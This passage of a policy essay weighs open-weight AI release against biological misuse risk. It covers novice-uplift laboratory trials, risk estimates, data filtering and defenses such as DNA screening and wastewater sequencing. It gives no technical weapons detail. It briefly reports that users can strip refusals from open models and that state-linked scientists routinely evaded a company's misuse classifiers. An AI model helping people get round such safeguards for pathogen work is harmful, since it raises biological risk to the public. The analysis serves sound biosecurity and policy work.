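In the baseline, publishing safeguarded weights causes an irreversible loss of 0.38 units, about the harm opportunistic attackers would do in seven months with an unsafeguarded model. That size is plausible for many kinds of fraud or hacking, but a pandemic could be far worse. If the loss were about 0.73 units and nothing else changed, controlled access would beat immediate release. Controlled access would also beat the defender-first window if the loss were about 1.2 units, which is three times the baseline and above the 0.90 maximum in even Commey's wider ranges.

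For biology, the answer still depends on how likely it is that publishing a particular model leads to a pandemic, because expected loss depends on probability as well as severity. A catastrophe a thousand times as bad as the baseline loss would add a tenth of that loss if it had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, and ten times that loss if it had a one-in-100 chance. The probability depends largely on how much the model helps people who could not otherwise manage an attack.

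Many people have little scientific training and rarely have a substitute for an expert's advice, so they would get nearly the full value of a released model. That value may be small if practical laboratory skill is still the main obstacle. But if models can overcome that obstacle, the risk of misuse by these people becomes the strongest argument against release, even if every hostile state already has what it needs.

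Slow defenses make a head start less useful. Suppose a new biological defense takes five years on average to develop and distribute, while sophisticated attackers take two years to find a substitute. A one-year window would work about 14% of the time, and a five-year window about 28%. These figures are probably too optimistic for vaccines, because the formula includes a small chance that defenders finish in the first month. A vaccine that needs at least a year of testing could not be ready within a one-year window. Defenders could still use the time for measures that do not require the model, such as cleaner indoor air.

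Wide release may also add less to biological defense than to computer security, because only a few specialist teams design vaccines. Safeguarded open weights win 60.4% of the time in the quarter of Commey's settings where scattered defenders add the most, and 26.8% of the time in the quarter where they add the least. Vaccine design is probably closer to the second case, though local disease surveillance might not be.

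The benefits to ordinary medical research favor open release, since an open model could help a cancer laboratory that has no access program to apply to. Still, the argument for open weights seems clearly weaker in biology than in computer security. Pilz and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that governments should watch for capabilities that strongly favor offense and prepare early to restrict their spread.

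### How fast capabilities spread

Restricting a model achieves less if everybody can soon download an equally good one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The difference in scores between open and closed models is about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

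The gap in cyber skills is somewhat longer. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in October 2026 for the newer GLM-5.3. The gap may not be shrinking steadily, but it is hard to tell because the two groups used different tests.

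Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles a new problem.

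None of these estimates is specific to biology, and AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities. But closed models have become strong in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at solving laboratory problems. If open models keep trailing closed ones by the usual interval, they will have the same knowledge within a year, unless their developers take steps to keep it out.

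Kimi K3 shows how quickly a powerful model can become public. The Chinese company Moonshot announced it with hosted access on July 16, 2026, and published the weights 11 days later, while the largest version of GPT-2 came out 264 days after GPT-2 was announced. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

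However, publishing the weights of Kimi K3 did not let everyone run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey reports that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips. Few small hospitals or lone attackers have those, although both could use the model through a company that hosts it. Smaller models need less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less, and its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that billions of people could use such models.

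Using a model is also getting much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test.

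Training gets cheaper too, so a capability can spread even if nobody publishes or steals the original weights. Pilz and colleagues cite an image-recognition model that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But laboratory work and clinical trials have not become cheaper nearly as fast.

If a similar open model will arrive in six months anyway, publishing now does less additional harm but also less good, because defenders would soon have had the other model. Publishing mostly changes the timing, by six months. That can still matter in biology. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, as in Righetti's scenario. Delaying that increase by six months would lower the chance of such an epidemic by roughly 0.4 percentage points. Whether this is worth the delay to medicine depends on what researchers would have done with the model in those six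 months.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers might be able to publish a model that is good at most of biology but has little knowledge of weapons by taking the dangerous material out of its training data. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests cannot achieve this, because the model still has the knowledge and users can remove the refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with about seven billion parameters, after filtering out text related to biological threats. These models did much worse on questions about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but about as well on unrelated tests. They also withstood extensive attempts to train the missing knowledge back in, and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training.

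Filtering training data is probably the most promising way to reconcile open weights with biological safety, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, so filtering works better against people who lack the knowledge than against those who already have it. The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a much larger model might use the rest of biology to work out some of the missing information.

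Filtering would also take useful knowledge away from some defenders, since a vaccine researcher may need the material that the developer removed. A developer could publish the filtered model for everyone and offer an unfiltered one through trusted access. Most biologists would then have a model that no company could take away, while the smaller group working on dangerous pathogens would still need approval to use the unfiltered one. This would help only if other developers also filtered their models, because attackers need just one good open model with the knowledge.

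Developers can also test for the worst case before they publish. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them adversarially to see how harmful someone else could make them. This is a better test for open weights than checking how often the original model refuses, since the developer cannot stop users from changing the model later.

### A pause on general release

Some companies are becoming more cautious even about hosted models. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters for detecting misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

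Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Better security would weaken the argument that sophisticated attackers will get the model anyway. In Commey's baseline, the access rate under restriction is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If theft accounts for that 0.25 difference, preventing it would eliminate the attackers' advantage.

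The release pause may not delay attackers for long. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival could soon offer a similar model, and an open-weight version might follow within a year. Meanwhile, scientists cannot use Anthropic's new models unless the company gives them separate access.

But Amodei's reasons go beyond the direct effect on attackers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that one company can put pressure on others to adopt responsible practices by showing that they are possible. This is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose the policy one would want for the whole field. If rivals also wait until their filters are good enough, the pause could delay attackers by much more than a few months. If they don't, Anthropic will have given up some revenue and delayed some research for a much smaller gain in safety.

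## How much AI helps a would-be biological attacker

The value of a pause like Anthropic's depends on how much the delayed model would have helped an attacker. People who favor restriction think AI could supply the local capability edge that most would-be attackers lack, while skeptics think it mostly helps with the easier steps.

Written tests can overstate how much AI helps a would-be attacker, because a good answer is useful only to someone who can carry it out, and laboratory work depends heavily on practical skill. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models.

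### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, make up for a lack of laboratory skill. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that stand in for the skills a biological attacker would need. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

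The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI, and the staff who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter.

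The main question was how many people in each group would complete all three of the core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main result) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| The task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

On the main result, one fewer person succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group, a difference far from statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than 2.5.

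The secondary results do give some evidence that AI helped. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant in the full sample. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference on one task was significant (*p* = 0.025), and in the full sample AI users finished that task about six days sooner. However, the researchers compared the groups this way on four tasks, and if AI made no difference to any of them, at least one of four independent comparisons would give a *p*-value this low about 10% of the time.

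AI users also tended to get further before getting stuck. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the probability that AI helped people progress, estimated with a statistical model, was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. An attacker with a year to work might turn that partial progress into success, or might stay stuck at the same step.

How people used AI may partly explain why it did not help more. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and heavier users did no better than light ones on the one task with enough successes to compare them. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice would struggle to recognize. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a description. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to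 see AI as less helpful, while people who could not use it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### What a trial of this size can rule out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. The tasks were much harder than expected, and with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

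The top of the confidence interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17%, if we take the internet group's rate as given. So the trial is strong evidence that fewer than a third of novices could complete the core tasks in eight weeks with help from mid-2025 models. It is weak evidence against the models doubling the success rate, and a doubling could matter a lot if many people tried.

After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. A 1.42-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would make completing all three about 2.9 times as likely, though that is slightly above the upper end of the interval for the main result.

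Real attackers might do better or worse than these participants. They could spend longer learning to use the models, and other people could build tools that make the models more useful. But they would also have to find their own laboratory and materials, connect the steps into one project and avoid attracting attention, all of which the trial left out. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

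The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was a 12% success rate with the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

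After learning the results, the forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated, the success rate with AI would be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts seem too low to rely on, because AI's scores on written biology tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the models people use now are more than a year newer. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

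Such a trial would be affordable. The first cost $1.9 million, less than it cost to create one leading set of biology test questions, but it took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks finding good people to run these trials is harder than funding them, and proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide.

### Why written tests find more uplift

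AI helps novices much more when the work can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison.

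The models alone often did even better than novices using them, so the novices probably weren't using the models' full abilities. That is some reason to expect more uplift as people get used to AI, even if the models stop improving.

Most company studies are closer to these tests than to the laboratory trial. In a typical study, people write a plan with or without a model, and experts grade it. Someone whose plan improves from 30% to 60% correct has doubled their score, but may still fail at the first step that requires manual skill. Amodei reported that by mid-2025 Anthropic's models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. It does not follow that two or three times as many people could have carried out an attack.

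The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. A doubling is well inside the confidence interval for the laboratory trial's main result, and a tripling is just outside it, so both findings could be right even if both were measurements of the same thing.

The most carefully defined company study, Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested how much an unreleased model helps people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise. This design measures help with creating a plan separately from help with improving one,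 which matters because an attacker who already has a decent plan may need only the second.

Experts who did not know which group had written each plan then judged its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. They rated the instruction in some of the AI-assisted plans as comparable to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. A model can apparently give expert-level instructions in biology without making novices' plans reliably better than they would be with a search engine. This result comes from one company's model, tested before release, and a stronger model could give a different one.

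Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier RAND study that gave some of 15 teams access to AI models from 2023. It found no significant difference in viability between those teams' attack plans and the other teams' plans (*p* = 0.64). With 15 teams, the study could detect only a large effect, and the models are now very old.

Company studies are fast, which matters because a company usually has between a few days and a few weeks from finishing a model to deciding whether to release it, rarely enough time for an eight-week laboratory trial. Companies can also test a model before its public release, which outside researchers can do only if the company gives them early access. But the company has a commercial interest in the result, and its uplift figure is hard to compare with another company's because their studies differ in participants, comparison groups and scoring.

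### Trained people and experts

The discussion so far is mostly about novices, but AI could be more dangerous in the hands of people who already know some biology. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 0.1% to 0.2% and a trained biologist's from 10% to 15%. The novice gets the larger relative uplift, because their chance doubles while the biologist's rises by half. But the biologist's chance rises by five percentage points and the novice's by only a tenth of a point, so 50 novices would have to try for every biologist before AI added as much risk through novices as through biologists.

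Trained people can also ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes. AI seems to help them on written tasks. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, people with doctorates scored about twice as high on one biology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, people with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, although even the best plans they wrote were not fully workable.

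No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps trained people do dangerous laboratory work. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and success is harder to define when the goal is something new. The work could also be dangerous, so a trial would need much stricter oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting ways to run such trials now.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's 2025 models as well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. This is a statement of uncertainty, not a finding that the models provide such help, but it is a significant change in little more than a year.

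AI might also help the best experts make something more harmful than they otherwise could. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) summarizes the relevant chapter of the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which found that AI could already design single molecules, including harmful ones. AI was much less useful for making an existing pathogen more dangerous, because that depends on many interactions that scientists do not understand well and have too little data about. The National Academies also concluded that no available tool could design a working virus from scratch. Later in 2025, researchers used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. This shows that such limits can change quickly, but it does not show that AI can design a virus that spreads among people.

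Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. Kaelber also thinks anyone who wanted to make a virus would still need vital supplies. This position falls between those of the people who expect AI to invent a supervirus and the biologists who dismiss the danger.

Kaelber cites a rise in the share of proteins designed to bind to a chosen target that actually do so, from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half by 2025. If each design succeeds independently, a team that wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have had to test about 3,000 designs in 2022 but only five in 2025. These figures come from ordinary drug research, and a protein that binds to its target is far from being a weapon. But the amount of testing required was one of the main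 things that kept such work in large laboratories, so smaller teams can now attempt it.

The most important tools for this kind of design are specialized programs rather than chatbots. Kaelber therefore expects that slowing down the leading language models, or strengthening their safeguards, would do less to prevent biological threats than to prevent cyberattacks. We can learn little about these specialized tools from the laboratory trial with novices, because its participants used general-purpose models on established tasks.

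RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which describes a 2025 workshop with about 25 experts, concludes that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how capable frontier models are or how much harm they might enable at worst.

### What is known of real attempts

The five users who hid their countries while seeking Claude's help with pathogens or toxins were all working scientists or groups of scientists. Anthropic found that several had ties to state research programs or military institutions. Three cases concerned viruses and two toxins. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

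The users got quite different amounts of help. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but had to use Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on its better ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judges that these models provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. Another user drafted a complete grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. In the two toxin cases, the classifier hardly interfered because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds.

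Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, calls them "chilling" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic is more cautious. It thinks the cases show that state-linked groups doing significant dual-use research want to use its models and routinely evade its controls to do so, but not that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

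Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people prepare for a natural outbreak, so the same conversation with an AI could belong to a weapons program or a vaccine program. The scientists themselves may not know which program they are working for. Most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program believed their research was basic or defensive.

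The cases also cannot show how much difference AI made, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without it. Writing a grant application in an hour instead of two weeks, for example, may bring the laboratory work forward by only two weeks. Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from the five cases either, because Anthropic picked them for being notable. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

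Other companies have published even less. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no private company had previously shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons, so the lack of reported cases elsewhere is very weak evidence that there were none. Also, nobody can monitor what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

I am most struck by the people involved in the five cases, who were skilled, apparently had laboratories, and had unclear motives. The ability-and-motive argument, by contrast, is mainly about unskilled people who want to kill. The cases make the risk of AI helping experts and state programs look more urgent, but they provide hardly any evidence about loners, who might use a model less often or be harder to notice.

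### From test results to a risk estimate

If a future trial did find that AI helps many more people make a dangerous virus, the importance of that finding would depend partly on how many of them would try. Righetti, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), combines six factors: how many people there are of each type, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill.

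In Righetti's AI scenario, an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates can make a known virus. The laboratory trial with novices does not quite rule out a gain of that size, since the top of its interval is nearly 11 percentage points above the internet group's rate. But its tasks were simpler than making a virus, so even a ten-point gain on them would probably mean a smaller gain in the ability to make one.

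The table shows what Righetti assumes about ability and willingness.

| Group | People | Able now | Able with AI | Would try each year, now | Would try each year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

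Multiplying the numbers in each row gives the expected number of attempts by capable people, before the authorities stop any. Today, people with doctorates account for about half of these attempts. In the AI scenario, they account for about a tenth, and science and engineering graduates account for more than two thirds. Expected attempts by people with doctorates double, while those by the other groups grow about 20-fold.

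In Righetti's AI scenario, about ten times as many people in these two groups are capable. Righetti also assumes that AI makes a capable person without a doctorate twice as likely to try. If AI changed only ability, the expected number of attempts in this scenario would be about 45% lower. Laboratory trials can't check the assumption about willingness to try, because they measure only what people can do.

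Willingness is also the factor with the least evidence, because there have been so few attacks. If capable people were ten times as likely to try as Righetti assumes, the expected number of deaths would be about ten times as high.

Righetti estimates that, with the assumptions as they stand, AI that coaches people to make known viruses and plan attacks would raise the expected toll from about 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000. If AI also helps people discover new viruses that could cause epidemics, the toll rises to about 50,000. Raising the ceiling in this way adds 36,000 deaths a year, three times the 12,000 added by coaching. This result is uncomfortable because researchers have studied help for novices far more than help that raises the ceiling.

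Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the AI scenario, compared with Righetti's rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Those medians are fairly close, but the reviewers' 90% range for the AI scenario ran from 0.1% to 3.3%. A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of ability.

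The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues disagreed widely about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The trial's results and one another's forecasts brought them noticeably closer together. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

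The same forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. They thought this fivefold uplift would raise the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. One reason the increase is not larger may be that their definition includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether novices can use AI. Righetti's estimate excludes accidents but also excludes states and larger groups, so it does not cover the kind of state-linked research in Anthropic's five cases.

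## Whether biological defense can catch up

Righetti estimates that about a fifth of releases grow into an epidemic. Better defenses could lower that share, and they would help whether or not AI companies kept dangerous knowledge from attackers. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that people should focus at least as much on how AI can expand the solutions as on how it threatens biosecurity.

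Some biological defenses work against many pathogens at once, either because most attackers have to pass through the same step or because many diseases spread in the same way. This weakens the argument of people who favor restriction, who doubt that defenders can catch up because they seem to need broad superiority.

If there are 100 routes to an attack and defenders completely close 90 of them, an attacker who can find one of the other ten is no worse off. If defenders instead check a step that all 100 routes share, and the check catches 90% of attempts, they stop nine attackers in ten whichever route each one chooses. The average coverage is 90% in both cases, but only the shared check works against an attacker who searches for gaps. Defenders may therefore be able to cover most threats without being ahead in every specialty. However, a flaw in a shared check affects every route, so defenders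 need several checks that fail for different reasons.

### What a month's delay costs

If cases in an outbreak double every four days, they double seven times in 28 days, so a response that starts 28 days late faces 128 times as many cases. A city health department might manage to trace the contacts of 100 patients, but probably not of 12,800.

A delay of that length is realistic. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019, and the world heard about the outbreak on December 31. The West African Ebola epidemic began in December 2013, but health officials did not identify the virus until March 2014. These are only two natural outbreaks, and a strange disease in a city with good laboratories might be detected sooner. However, an attacker could start an outbreak in several places at once, which would give officials less time.

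Vaccines take longer. Britain authorized the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to cut this to 100 days. But if cases doubled every four days, they would multiply about 34 million times in that period. A real outbreak would slow long before cases grew that much, as people stayed home or became immune, but the vaccine would still arrive too late for a great many people. Manufacturers would also have to make billions of doses.

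A 100-day vaccine is much more useful if something else slows the outbreak first. In the table, each case initially infects three other people, and a new round of infections happens about every 6.3 days, which gives the four-day doubling time.

| People each case infects | Change in new cases after 28 days | Change after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 times as many | 34 million times as many |
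| 1.8 | 13 times as many | 11,000 times as many |
| 1.2 | 2.2 times as many | 18 times as many |
| 0.9 | 37% fewer | 81% fewer |

At 1.2 infections per case, late detection is harmful but not disastrous, and the vaccine arrives while the outbreak is still fairly small. Defenders therefore do not have to be fast at everything, because reducing transmission early gives them more time for the slower work.

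### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and a small number of companies and countries supply the complex kinds. Screening therefore reduces the advantage attackers get from being able to choose among many threats, and helps preserve defenders' advantage in access to materials.

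IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers have to screen before the risk falls meaningfully. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, 90% recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers can buy DNA cheaply and easily.

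Screening can work even if only some suppliers do it, as long as attackers cannot tell which ones. If 80% of dangerous orders went to suppliers that screen, and those suppliers caught 90% of them, each dangerous order would have a 72% chance of being caught. Many people would give up at those odds, especially if suppliers report suspicious orders to the police. If 80% of suppliers screened, the chance could be higher or lower than 72%, because those suppliers may not receive 80% of the dangerous orders.

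Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis. Private organizations developed screening software a few years later, and American practice then grew through a series of reactions by companies and the federal government.

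The rules became much stricter on November 5, 2026, when the White House issued a national screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier has to:

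- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers itself, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against their whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

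The United States still has no law that requires every supplier to screen. The new policy does not cover privately funded buyers, a future president can change it, and NIST's part depends on funding. Two bills would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January. The House bill, introduced in August, was still in committee according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term.

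The main burdens of screening are software, staff to review flagged orders, and delays for some honest customers. Suppliers that screen have to compete with any that don't, which helps explain why major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in a June open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

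American law does not bind a foreign company selling to a foreign customer. But Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling in the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Screening also has known technical gaps, and Joshua and colleagues accept that it may become less robust than they had hoped.

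### Looking for any pathogen

An ordinary diagnostic test looks for one disease, so it can miss a new one. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as wastewater from a city or an airport. It could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen before doctors notice a pattern among their patients. This reduces the attacker's advantage in speed, and partly the advantage of choosing among many threats.

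The time gained depends on how sensitive the system is. A system that detects an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 1,000 does so about 3.3 doublings earlier, which is 13 days in the example outbreak. Each further tenfold improvement gains another 13 days. Taking samples daily instead of weekly gains about three more days on average. These gains help only if officials act quickly, since taking two weeks to confirm a result would cancel the benefit of a tenfold more sensitive system.

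False alarms may make officials slow to act. If 1,000 sites each test once a week and one test in 1,000 gives a false alarm, there will be about 52 false alarms a year. If a dangerous new outbreak occurs once a decade, officials will investigate about 520 false alarms for every real one. A second test on each suspicious sample would help a great deal. AI might also help to sort the results, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) lists AI-enabled disease surveillance as an investment for the United States.

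The United States monitors wastewater for some diseases, but it does not have the nationwide system that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose in *Deterrence by Resilience*. They want the law to specify how much of the country the system must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. They also want long-term partnerships with sequencing companies and laboratories, so that capacity does not disappear between emergencies.

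Surveillance is hard to fund because a successful year looks like one in which nothing happened. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a multi-year trust fund with emergency money that is released automatically. As an invented example, suppose a network costs $1 billion a year, each year carries a 1% chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion, and earlier detection would prevent 5% of the damage. The network would prevent $5 billion in damage a year on average. Most of that benefit might come from natural pandemics, so the case for surveillance does not depend on agreeing about how likely an attack is.

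### Cleaner air and protective equipment

Filters, ventilation and respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) protect against airborne pathogens whichever one an attacker chooses, which greatly reduces the attacker's advantage of choosing the pathogen. They also reduce the attacker's advantage in speed, because filters that are already running work from the first day of an outbreak.

If ventilation clears the equivalent of two roomfuls of air an hour from a well-mixed room, adding a filter that clears four more triples the removal rate of infectious particles and cuts their concentration to a third. Suppose cleaner air prevents two thirds of the infections in such rooms, and those rooms account for 60% of all infections. Total infections then fall by 40%, and each case infects 1.8 people instead of three.

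Filters alone would not stop that outbreak. But if respirators prevent a third of the remaining infections, each case infects 1.2 people. If isolating patients then prevents a quarter of the infections still left, each case infects 0.9 people and the outbreak shrinks. None of the three measures has to be nearly perfect. Together they would achieve less if they mostly prevented the same infections, and very little against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

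Protective equipment has to be in the right place before an outbreak, because a hospital that runs out of respirators in the second week cannot wait for a factory to expand. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want the government to invest in the capacity to supply such equipment rapidly. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) looks for physical ways to prepare for especially challenging biological threats.

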